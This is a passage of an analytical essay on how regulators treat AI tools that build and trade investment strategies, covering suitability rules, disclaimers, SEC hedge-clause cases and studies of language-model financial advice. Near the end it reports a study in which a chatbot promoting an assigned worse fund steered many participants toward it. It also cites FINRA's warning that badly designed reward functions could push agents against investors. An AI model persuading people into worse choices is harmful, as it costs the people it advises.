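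Suggesting an improvement to a disappointing backtest looks most like a recommendation. In Composer's tutorial, the writer replaced a foreign fund with BITO, the bitcoin fund. If the tool had proposed that swap itself and said it would double the annual return, it would have named one investment to drop and another to buy, responded to one customer's strategy and given a reason to act. The user's request wouldn't help the firm much, because a human broker who answers "What should I buy?" with the name of a fund has also made a recommendation.

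The firm could reply that it was suggesting another test, not a trade. That argument is reasonable for a draft but weak for a live strategy, where accepting the change would cause the account to trade. The firm would have a better defence if the tool ran the user's rule with every fund in a category the user chose and displayed all the results. The user would then also see how many versions the tool had tried.

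Firms may worry that an objection would itself count as a recommendation. That worry is reasonable for a message such as "Half your money is in chip shares, so buy an index fund instead", which uses the customer's data and proposes a trade. It is less reasonable for "This backtest leaves out three companies that failed", which does neither. NASD Regulation encouraged firms to explain clearly the "use and limitations" of their tools. A broker therefore has some legal reason to be careful about saying whether a strategy suits the customer, but little legal reason to keep quiet about a bad backtest.

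### How Public's adviser checks a Generated Asset

Public has put a registered adviser behind Generated Assets, which should in principle protect users more than a broker would. Public tells users that the tool's output isn't individualized advice and that they alone are responsible for deciding whether to invest. Once they invest, however, an affiliate called Public Advisors manages the account for an annual fee. Public Advisors' *Form ADV Part 2A Firm Brochure* (2026), a disclosure document filed with the SEC, shows that the affiliate also provides the tool. Public Advisors therefore treats the tool's output as information rather than advice, and its duties as a manager begin after the user has accepted that output.

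Before opening an account, the client answers a questionnaire about financial goals, risk tolerance and time horizon. Public Advisors then assesses whether a Generated Assets strategy "in general" fits the answers. As described, the check doesn't depend on what is in the index, so an index of 40 dividend-paying companies would get the same result as one of four lossmaking space companies. If the strategy doesn't fit, the client can choose another product, or confirm that they understand the risks and go ahead.

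The questionnaire might catch the problem with the house deposit, because it covers the time horizon. It probably wouldn't reveal that the engineer's salary depends on the chip industry, unless it covers more than the brochure mentions. It can't detect a false thesis or survivorship bias in a backtest.

Public Advisors does check specific choices in its safest product. A client who opens a Treasury account picks a "ladder", a set of US government bonds with different maturities, and the adviser compares it with the client's time horizon. If the two conflict, the adviser recommends reconsidering the ladder, choosing another product or using a savings account. Public's brokerage arm does something similar for the wealthier customers it invites to its Concierge programme. According to Public's *Investment Recommendations*, its representatives review suitability information before recommending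 where these customers should put their cash. The company can evidently check whether a particular investment suits a particular person. It does so for Treasury bonds and cash, where a mistake would usually cost little, but not for a stock index that AI wrote from one sentence.

After the purchase, the adviser's discretion is narrow. It trades to rebalance the account on the client's schedule, handle deposits and withdrawals, and raise cash for fees. It generally doesn't monitor individual accounts, although it asks clients to confirm their financial profile once a year. If the chip thesis collapses, the software will still rebalance the account back into chip shares.

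One can fairly defend this arrangement, since the client wanted an index of their own design, the fee is a modest 0.49% a year, and the brochure plainly describes the service's limits. The SEC allows an adviser and client to agree on a limited service, and an adviser that second-guessed every index would be selling a different product. But the client supplied only a theme, from which the adviser's own software chose the companies. As far as I can tell from the rules, it is an open question whether the adviser can treat that choice as falling outside its advice, and the disclaimer alone won't settle it.

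Little money depends on the answer yet, since Public Advisors managed about $25 million across all its products in March 2026. The firm has a financial interest in clients going ahead with a strategy, because it earns the management fee and its affiliated broker receives payments that rise with trading volume. The brochure discloses these conflicts.

### When a language model judges the fit

For a more thorough check, a firm could have a language model compare the strategy with everything the firm knows about the customer. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, give reason to doubt that this would work well. They created 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings, debt, stated risk tolerance and other features varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

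No single portfolio is correct for a given client, so Ross and Lo measured which client features changed the models' answers. For each type of asset, they fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation from those features, then calculated each feature's share of the predictive weight. The table shows the results without web search.

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, shares | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | Most important feature for cash and savings |
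|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | Risk tolerance, 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | Risk tolerance, 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | Risk tolerance, 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | Liquid assets, 29.8% |

They summarized this with a concentration score, the sum of each feature's squared share, which equals 1 if a single feature determines everything. GPT-4o scored 0.780 for stocks, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, whose share of 0.882 contributes 0.778 when squared. Age and time horizon were secondary, and income hardly mattered. The models mostly gave stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative.

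The paper's conclusion that models largely follow stated risk tolerance is more accurate for GPT-4o than for its successors. GPT-5.4's recommendations reflected a wider range of facts, and its advice on how much cash a client should hold depended most on the client's liquid assets. For tax-advantaged accounts, all four models' recommendations depended most on whether the client was saving for education, which is sensible because one of the products was a college savings plan.

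The study also doesn't compare the models with human advisers, who would surely put more of a bolder client's money in shares too. Because it varies every feature independently, some of its client profiles are unrealistic, such as a 75-year-old with a time horizon of more than 30 years. A model given such a profile might reasonably fall back on what the client said they wanted. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with realistic profiles.

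Requiring the models to search the web helped in some ways. They spread clients' money more widely, and GPT-4o relied much less on clients' risk tolerance when deciding how much cash to hold. But the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios when they searched, and GPT-4o's allocations to shares depended slightly more on a few features.

The result is still worrying for a strategy builder. Stated risk tolerance measures how much risk someone is willing to take, but suitability also depends on how much they can afford to lose. Ross and Lo point to evidence that people overstate their tolerance in rising markets, which is also when they are likely to ask for a portfolio of AI leaders. A model that relies on the user's self-description would then approve the portfolio largely because of the rising market that made the user want it.

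### Agents the broker doesn't control

The rules for brokers were written for recommendations that come from the broker. On Robinhood, a recommendation may come from an outside agent that the customer has connected. Robinhood (2026) states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that customers assume all the risk of the agents' orders. If that description is legally correct, an agent can read a customer's holdings, propose a trade and place it without anyone being legally required to check its suitability for the customer.

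The 2001 notice covers a roughly similar case. NASD Regulation thought that a broker could take on suitability obligations by linking to another website, depending on what information passed between them, how far the broker endorsed the site's content and how the two firms were related. Robinhood passes account data to the agent and accepts its orders, but disclaims any endorsement. The agent is harder to present as a third party in the in-app version, though its status will depend on who builds and controls it.

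The agent's developer might instead count as an investment adviser, because the Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the Act doesn't cover publishers of newsletters and other impersonal advice. Advice from an agent that reads a customer's account isn't impersonal, but a company that sells a general-purpose assistant by subscription can argue that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice.

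Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, asked the SEC in a June letter, also signed by several colleagues, whether using an outside agent changes a broker's obligations under Regulation Best Interest and when an agent or its developer would have to register. They requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that date, the blog elmerdata.ai wrote as if the SEC had not replied. It noted that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late or never, and that replies may go to the members without being published.

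The SEC has mostly said that existing principles are enough. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that it is a mistake to think AI needs "an entirely new regulatory regime". He added that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That principle helps little with Robinhood, because the company could say that the customer deployed the agent.

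Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, has been more open about the gaps. In February, he acknowledged that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as marketing or investment advice, or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). By October, he was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

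In July 2023, the SEC proposed a broader rule that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, whether or not the firm made a recommendation. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and Foster and Sherman want it to return to the issue. The rule could have covered a design that encouraged needless trading because the broker earns money from each order. It wouldn't have done much about an unintentionally overfit backtest, because a firm can mislead a customer that way without any conflict of interest.

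FINRA has paid more attention to agents, but mainly as a supervision issue. Its annual report of December 2025 was the first to discuss their risks, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One risk it listed was poorly designed reward functions, which could lead an agent to optimize for something that harms investors. Training a model on users' approval seems to be an example. FINRA later asked firms for feedback on agents, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that some firms were exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders.

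The next annual report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include keeping detailed activity logs and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems. These are suggestions, and they seem to concern agents that firms run themselves. Still, it is odd that FINRA suggests keeping a broker's own agents out of trading systems while the broker's customers can connect theirs.

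### The European Union

Under Europe's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the service a firm provides determines which of three levels of checking applies.

| Check | When it applies | What the firm assesses | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Personal investment advice and portfolio management | Knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance | The firm may not recommend the investment or make it for the client |
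| Appropriateness | Other services, especially for complex products such as options | Knowledge and experience only | The firm warns the client, who can usually still go ahead |
| None (execution-only) | Simple products, such as listed shares, at the client's initiative | Nothing | The firm only has to warn that it hasn't made an assessment |

A European user who codes their own trading rules for ordinary shares would probably get no assessment, much like an American user. If the strategy trades options, the firm would have to ask whether the user understands options. That check has no direct equivalent in the American regulations described above, and it could be useful when a tool makes complex strategies as easy to build as simple ones. But it tests the user's general knowledge of the product, so a user with a bad strategy could still pass.

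It is again unclear whether a theme builder's output counts as personal advice. EU rules treat a recommendation as personal advice if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. A list of chip stocks that anyone typing the same words would receive may not meet that definition, even if it would count as a call to action under the American test.

European rules may be stricter about ready-made strategies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has advised national regulators that copy trading, in which an account automatically follows someone else's trades, can count as portfolio management when the client doesn't approve each trade. If Composer offered its community library in Europe, it might therefore have to carry out a full suitability assessment before a user could activate a strategy from it. ESMA also warned firms in May 2024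 that using AI doesn't reduce their duty to act in clients' best interests, and that their management remains responsible for what the AI does.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept similar categories after leaving the EU and then added the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and give them information they can understand. The duty applies even when a firm makes no recommendation, so it also covers a tool that only follows instructions.

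This duty seems the most likely of the rules discussed here to require an objection to the evidence. If a firm's own data show that most users mistake a survivorship-biased backtest for a realistic forecast, the firm can foresee the harm and would find it hard to argue that the backtest chart is understandable. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the duty, doesn't expect firms to protect customers from every risk those customers understood and accepted. A firm could respond by explaining backtests better to all users, without commenting on any particular user's thesis.

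The FCA has also tried to reduce firms' fear of giving advice by accident. Since April 2026, firms with permission have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of customers with similar characteristics, without fully assessing each customer. The FCA has preferred to regulate AI through the Consumer Duty and its other existing rules instead of writing new ones.

### India

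India regulates trading algorithms as well as investment advice. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) published a framework for retail algorithmic trading in February 2025 and phased it in until April 2026. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer, outside providers must register with the stock exchanges, and every algorithmic order must carry an identifying tag. People who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they exceed ten orders per second, a threshold the exchanges set. A user whose strategy rebalances once a day would be far below that.

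SEBI also distinguishes between "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic they can't. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again with a new report. These rules come closer than the American suitability rules to requiring someone to write down why a strategy should work, although a report could still leave out how many versions the provider tried.

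Composer's fixed rules would probably qualify as a white box, because the user can read them. An agent that decides afresh each morning what to buy looks more like a black box, and its provider would struggle to write a research report on logic that isn't fixed in advance. SEBI has separately made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they use, including tools they buy.

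## What disclaimers do in law and what readers do with them

When the law doesn't require a firm to check a user's strategy, the firm usually attaches a disclaimer. The disclaimer may warn the user of a risk, discourage a lawsuit or qualify the tool for a legal exemption. Wording that qualifies a tool for an exemption can be a poor warning, and companies that sell AI strategy builders seem to have written much of their disclaimer text to qualify for the exemption.

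### What Public and Robinhood tell users

Public describes the backtest in Generated Assets as "an interactive analysis tool" that calculates how the securities a user selected would have performed. It says the returns are hypothetical and that results "may vary with each use and over time". Users are "solely responsible for deciding whether to invest", and Public's advisory affiliate disclaims responsibility for any losses from relying on the output.

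For trades by outside agents, Robinhood does not guarantee the "accuracy, completeness, or suitability of any agent output". Customers must monitor their positions and make sure the agent works as they intended, though Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". To help, it sends customers a notification of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent with one tap.

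Robinhood's own AI assistant has a different disclaimer. Its *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* includes the phrases "hypothetical in nature" and "not guarantees of future results", which Public also uses. Both closely match a sentence that FINRA prescribes.

### The rules behind the wording

FINRA generally prohibits brokers from projecting performance or implying that past performance will recur. FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* makes a limited exception for interactive tools that carry certain disclosures. The SEC used FINRA's definition of such a tool in its Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, which governs advertising by investment advisers. The SEC's rule matters more for Generated Assets because Public's advisory affiliate provides the tool.

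The Marketing Rule treats a backtest as "hypothetical performance", meaning results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved. An adviser that advertises such results needs policies to ensure that they are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. It must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations in a way that audience can understand. The SEC intended these advertisements only for investors with the resources and expertise to analyse them, and noted that wanting high returns doesn't make someone a suitable audience. An adviser that shows backtests in an app anyone can download would have difficulty meeting that standard.

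An interactive analysis tool avoids those conditions if the adviser makes four disclosures nearly the same as FINRA's. The table compares them with the wording on Public's product page.

| What the firm must disclose | Public's wording |
|---|---|
| The criteria and method, including limitations and key assumptions | The backtest calculates how "your specific selection of securities" would have performed |
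| That results may vary with each use and over time | The same phrase, almost word for word |
| Where applicable, which investments the tool considers, how it selects them, whether it favours any, and that others may be as good or better | AI agents screen thousands of stocks against the prompt; nothing about possible better alternatives |
| That the outcomes are hypothetical | "hypothetical in nature", followed by most of FINRA's prescribed sentence |
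| No matching condition | "solely responsible for deciding whether to invest" |

Public's page links to fuller disclosures, which may cover what the page leaves out. The "solely responsible" sentence is more relevant to whether the tool's output counts as a recommendation.

The phrase about varying results dates from the original rule, which FINRA's predecessor adopted in 2005, before these products existed. In a retirement calculator that draws random market returns, it means two runs will give slightly different answers. In Generated Assets, it could mean the AI chooses different companies when a user enters the same prompt twice. The same phrase satisfies the condition in both cases, but the second kind of variation matters much more because a user could keep regenerating the list until the backtest looked good.

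The requirement to disclose limitations could do more for users. Leaving out companies that have since failed seriously limits a backtest, so there is a good argument that a firm must already disclose the omission. An expert might infer the problem from the words "your specific selection of securities", but a beginner probably wouldn't.

### Whether a backtest qualifies

Both definitions cover tools that produce simulations and statistical analyses and "present the likelihood of various investment outcomes". The clearest example is a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of possible futures. A saver might learn from it that their money lasts until age 90 in 78% of them. A backtest follows a single historical path, so a user who sees it end with $16,200 learns little about their chance of losing money over the next three years.

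The SEC's reasons for the exclusion also fit a backtest poorly. It considered the excluded tools less risky partly because they typically show a range of outcomes based on the investor's own situation, but a request for chipmakers with high margins contains nothing about the user's savings or plans. The SEC was also worried about backtests specifically, because an adviser can keep changing a strategy "until it can generate attractive results", and it cited the paper by Bailey and colleagues on overfitting as evidence. In a strategy builder, the user makes the changes and isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the resulting chart can be just as misleading.

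Firms have reasonable counterarguments. A backtest is a simulation, the user operates it, and Public shows returns over several periods along with the largest falls. The Marketing Rule lists backtests as hypothetical performance but excludes interactive tools, so a tool could qualify for the exclusion even though it produces backtests. A firm might also argue that it is only answering the user, since the rule exempts replies to an investor's unsolicited request. That argument seems weaker for Public, which invites people to backtest their ideas.

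Based on the wording alone, a plain backtest seems more likely than not to fall outside the definition, although the SEC could accept a looser reading. A firm could reduce the doubt by showing likelihoods, for example by resampling the portfolio's past returns and reporting how often it trailed other chipmakers over five simulated years. Users would learn more from this than from a single line on a chart, though hindsight in the choice of stocks would still inflate the results.

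Brokers face tighter limits than advisers. FINRA has been trying to relax its ban on projections since November 2023. SEC staff approved its first proposal in July 2024, but the SEC suspended the approval a week later, according to Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026). A new version, published in the Federal Register on 25 February 2026, would let brokers show projected and targeted returns in limited circumstances, but not backtests, according to both Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues and Mondaq's *Take Two*. A broker's backtesting tool would therefore still depend on the exception in Rule 2214, and on the same question of whether one past path shows a likelihood.

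### What a disclaimer cannot do

Meeting the conditions for an exemption doesn't make misleading information legal. Under FINRA Rule 2214, firms must still comply with FINRA's other rules and with the laws against fraud. FINRA can also demand access to a broker's tool, require changes and stop the broker from offering the tool until the broker has made them.

Advisers also have little room to limit their liability to clients with a hedge clause. In 2019, the SEC wrote that there are "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser could lawfully use one to disclaim liability that a retail client cannot waive. Carlton Fields' *Investment Adviser Hedge Clauses* quotes the SEC's reasoning that such a clause is likely to mislead clients into not exercising their rights. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, but clients who think it is valid won't sue, so the SEC treats the clause itself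 as a violation of the antifraud rules.

In two cases, the SEC charged online advisers over both misleading marketing and a hedge clause. The SEC (2023) charged Titan, which sold complex strategies through a mobile app, in its first case under the amended Marketing Rule. The SEC (2024) charged Global Predictions over false claims about its use of AI. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

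| | Titan, August 2023 | Global Predictions, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Annualized" returns of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy | "First regulated AI financial advisor"; tax-loss harvesting that it didn't offer |
| Clause | Gave clients the false impression that they had waived claims they couldn't waive | Disclaimed liability for "any claim or demand" and made clients cover certain claims by third parties |
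| Main findings | Misleading hypothetical performance, no policies for advertising it, improper hedge clause | False statements about AI, Marketing Rule violations, impermissible hedge clause |
| Payment | $850,000 penalty, plus $192,454 in disgorgement and interest | $175,000 penalty |

Titan reached its figure by assuming that the strategy's performance over its first three weeks would continue for a year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to 2,700% over a year. The SEC found the advertisement misleading because it left out material information such as that assumption.

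According to Davis Polk (2024), Global Predictions also showed hypothetical performance to a mass audience instead of matching it to an intended one. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Prunes Use of Hedge Clauses* describes Global Predictions' contract and a September 2024 case against ClearPath Capital Partners. ClearPath's client agreements included savings clauses, which preserve rights that clients can't legally waive, but the SEC still found that the firm's disclaimers violated the law.

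The SEC has kept this position under Paul Atkins, although it has brought fewer cases. On 20 January 2026, it settled with two related advisers named FamilyWealth, whose clients were mostly retail investors. McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* reports that their agreement preserved rights under "any federal or state securities law". The SEC still found the language misleading when read as a whole, according to Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* (2026). The advisers paid $150,000, but that penalty covered four violations, and those in the earlier cases also covered several, so the penalty for a hedge clause alone can't be determined from these amounts.

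Other recent changes matter less for backtests. In January 2026, SEC staff gave advisers more flexibility in how they calculate fees in performance figures and whom they pay for endorsements, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Provides Additional Marketing Rule Flexibility With New FAQs*. Most enforcement under the rule still concerns hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. The Titan case ended in July 2025, when the SEC closed the fund for the firm's affected clients and authorized the transfer of the remaining money to the Treasury in its *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025).

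None of these cases involved a user who built a strategy and ran the backtest. Still, the loss disclaimer from Public's adviser looks somewhat like a hedge clause, since the adviser is registered with the SEC and serves retail clients. Public can argue that the disclaimer covers only the tool's output, but that argument works only if the output isn't advice. Robinhood offers agentic trading as a broker, so the SEC's position on advisers' hedge clauses doesn't apply directly. But brokers can't contract out of their duties either, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with it.

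### How readers respond to warnings

A warning can meet a regulator's requirements without affecting the people who read it. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested advertisements for a mutual fund with high past returns. Some participants saw no warning, and others saw the kind the SEC requires, which says that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. The SEC warning didn't make people less willing to invest or lower the returns they expected. A stronger warning, which told another group that high returns generally don't persist, appeared to be much more effective.

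The standard warning may fail because nearly all evidence falls short of a guarantee. Good exam results don't guarantee a successful career, but most people would still take them as a good sign. A reader can likewise accept that nothing is guaranteed and still believe that a fund with high returns is the best bet, a belief that the stronger warning directly contradicts.

The experiment was hypothetical and concerned a fund that someone else managed. A user who has spent an evening refining a strategy may be harder to persuade, even with the stronger warning. But the result gives little reason to expect much effect from the sentence FINRA prescribes, which also ends with a statement that results are "not guarantees".

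European regulators have tried specific figures. Since August 2018, firms that sell contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, have had to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lose money. When ESMA introduced the rule, it cited national studies in which 74% to 89% of accounts typically lost money. The warning's effect is hard to isolate because ESMA limited leverage at the same time. Such a figure at least gives users a realistic starting point. A strategy builder could publish its own, such as the share of activated strategies that trailed an index fund over the following year, as long as it counted the strategies that users abandoned.

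Warnings about AI output can change behaviour, though not always for the better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

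In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates, and tested several ways to discourage overreliance, including a disclaimer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to trust the AI. If investors respond the same way, a general warning about AI errors could put them off sound strategies as well as bad ones. Neither task involved investing, where people often wait years to find out whether they were right.

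### The case for general disclaimers

Disclaimers do help careful users. They will learn from Robinhood's page that an agent may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and from Public's that the benchmark's returns don't account for fees. A company shouldn't have to withhold a tool from everyone because some customers skip the disclaimers.

It is also fair to state openly who is responsible for what. A user who wants to test an idea without an adviser's approval can choose a service that doesn't promise to vet it and charges less as a result. If the firm were liable for every disappointing strategy, it would probably offer fewer strategies or charge much more.

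The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) assumes that an adviser would spend 20 hours preparing the information that must accompany hypothetical performance, and three hours on each update. As a rough estimate, at three hours each, individually reviewing the 2,500 or more indexes that Public's users created in a month would take at least 7,500 hours of staff time, far more than the adviser's fees could pay for.

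This is a strong argument against having a person review every index, but a weaker one for showing every user the same text, because software that can run a backtest can also report how many versions the user has tried.

### A statement about one strategy

Suppose two users each have a five-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, but one tested a single rule and the other kept the best of 45 independent versions. Luck alone would produce a ratio at least that high 1.3% of the time for the first user and 44% of the time for the second, yet a general disclaimer would be identical on both charts.

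A general disclaimer can still correct a beginner who thinks all backtests are forecasts, but it can't help anyone tell these two charts apart. A statement that the second chart shows the best of 45 versions could help, if the user understands why the number matters. Many won't, so the tool would probably also have to explain that luck alone would produce a similar result nearly half the time. The experiment by Mercer and colleagues offers some support for this, since the warning that worked gave people a reason to expect lower returns. But the experiment didn't test a count of versions, which might have less effect on someone already attached to a strategy.

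Firms may feel safer with general text because FINRA supplies the wording of the main disclosure, while a specific warning can be wrong. If the tool miscounted the versions, a user who lost money could blame the firm. A specific warning would also create a record that the firm knew about the weakness.

The Titan case suggests that leaving out a specific fact has legal risks too. The SEC objected that Titan hadn't told investors about the three-week assumption behind its number, and a standard warning about past performance would not have supplied that information. A firm that shows a user the best of 45 backtests without mentioning the other 44 is in a better position than Titan, because the user ran the tests and at least knows there were others. That defence is much weaker if an AI agent ran the tests and showed the user only the best result.

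## The case for building what the user asks

A firm that tells users how many versions of a strategy they have tried will annoy some who only wanted the strategy built. It could instead defer to users, building what they ask for and criticizing it only on request. The arguments for deference don't depend on users being right about the market.

### The user's money

Users risk their own money on a strategy, so the decision seems to be theirs, just as it would be if they spent the money on a boat. Some theses also express a preference rather than a prediction. A user who wants an energy portfolio without oil companies may accept a lower return for the sake of their values, and one who puts $500 into space stocks may enjoy following them. If the tool warned either of them that the portfolio might trail the index, it would be treating a preference as a mistake.

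This is a convincing argument against refusing to build a strategy, but an objection leaves the choice with the user and may even help them choose. Suppose a backtest left out three failed firms, so a user believes a theme returned 14.9% a year when it actually returned 7.0%. The user hasn't accepted the lower return for the sake of their values, because they don't know about it.

The argument limits what a tool should object to. If a user excludes oil companies on principle, the tool shouldn't dispute the principle, though it could point out that the list still includes a refinery. A taste for risk is harder to judge, because a tool can't easily distinguish a lasting preference from excitement about a rising market. It could show how many dollars the user's account would lose in a 50% fall and leave the decision to the user.

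### What the tool doesn't know

A tool that can't forecast markets seems poorly placed to reject someone else's forecast. Even the model in Chen and Pu's study, which picked winners fairly well, couldn't identify losers.

The case against challenging users is stronger when their ideas are unusual. If everyone already believed an idea, share prices would reflect it and there would be little left to earn, so the most profitable ideas often look doubtful to most people. A language model trained on what people have written may also rate those ideas poorly. If its objections led users to drop them, millions of people could end up holding shares in much the same famous companies.

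AI advice can influence people whether or not it is good. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then showed each person either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, both generated from the same product information, and let them revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two appeared in participants' final portfolios. If a popular model tended to advise against investing in small companies, its advice could move a lot of money away from them.

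Models can also get textbook questions wrong. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with ten common financial misconceptions and ten matching correct statements, five times each. On average it agreed with several of the misconceptions, and on some topics it switched between agreeing and disagreeing across attempts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

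These are good reasons for a tool not to declare a thesis false. But a tool can detect, without forecasting, that a backtest left out bankrupt companies or that the user kept the best of 45 versions. Such objections don't favour the consensus. Hindsight inflates the backtests of famous winners the most, so a tool that checked for it would probably flag popular theses more often than obscure ones. The concern about consensus applies better to economic arguments, such as the claim that high margins attract competitors. A tool can still raise these arguments as points to consider, since the user may know why they don't apply.

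### Access and discipline

Hedge funds have programmers to test and automate their ideas. If a tool refused to do this for someone with $5,000 until they had defended their idea, it would preserve the funds' advantage.

The tools may also help users trade better than they otherwise would. *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011) summarizes research showing that private investors trade too much, sell winners too early and hold losers too long. In one study it cites, individual investors in Taiwan lost 3.8% a year as a group. Someone who automates a selling rule has to switch it off before they can act on panic. Even a strategy based on a worthless thesis could therefore leave an impulsive trader better off, so it is unfair to compare it only with an index fund.

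The right comparison is with what users would otherwise do, and brokers that hold customers' earlier trading records could make it. But automation only makes trades follow set rules. A user can still choose those rules on impulse, perhaps because they regret missing a rally, and replace them a week later. Better habits don't guarantee better returns either. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) found that advisers at a large Swiss retail bank hurt the performance of their clients' stock trades, even though they reduced some of those clients' biases.

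Professional investors have programmers to build their backtests, but an analyst at a fund will usually also have to defend a backtest to colleagues before anyone invests based on it. A tool that builds what ordinary investors ask for without challenging it gives them only part of that support.

### The cost of a warning

People stop reading warnings that appear all the time, so users of a tool that objects to every request will learn to dismiss its objections, including the one that would have saved them money. They can also leave. A Robinhood customer whose agent objects too much can connect a different one, and a Composer user can take the same idea to a competitor. If careful firms lose their customers to careless ones, their objections no longer protect those customers.

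Constant warnings do seem likely to drive people away, but that is a reason to raise fewer and better objections. It is less clear that an occasional objection has the same effect. In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios after seeing the recommendation. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision. This suggests users would tolerate an objection better if they knew the tool would build the strategy anyway.

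How well an objection fits the user's expertise also matters. In another of their studies, Ross and colleagues matched a chatbot's explanations to how financially sophisticated each participant claimed to be, or pitched them too high or too low. Matched explanations reduced belief in a misconception by 54 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Explanations pitched too low reduced it by about 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing. Explanations pitched too high worked about as well as matched ones. A standard warning written for beginners may therefore be the kind experienced users are most likely to dismiss.

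Brokers could measure whether objections drive customers away by showing objections to a random half of users and counting how many in each half stay. They should count for at least a year, because customers who lose money on a bad strategy may also leave.

### Who benefits from an objection

A firm that lets its tool criticize strategies could have it criticize the ones that earn the firm least. A warning that a portfolio of chip stocks is too concentrated may be true, but if the next sentence offers the firm's own managed fund, the user has reason to wonder whether the warning was meant to sell the fund.

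Human advisers have behaved much like this. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers with different portfolios. Some portfolios chased past returns, a bias that suited the advisers' financial interests. Others went against those interests, such as a portfolio of low-fee index funds or one with stock in the client's employer. The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

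A chatbot can be more persuasive than a person in this role. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had 2,100 online participants choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests 100 units at a time, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units before any market growth, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. The second fund is therefore better for that person whatever the market does, though the first is better for anyone who invests less than about 67 units at a time.

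The researchers randomly assigned each adviser one of the funds to promote. The AI adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The table gives the share of participants who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

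Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot's bad advice therefore did slightly more harm than its good advice did good.

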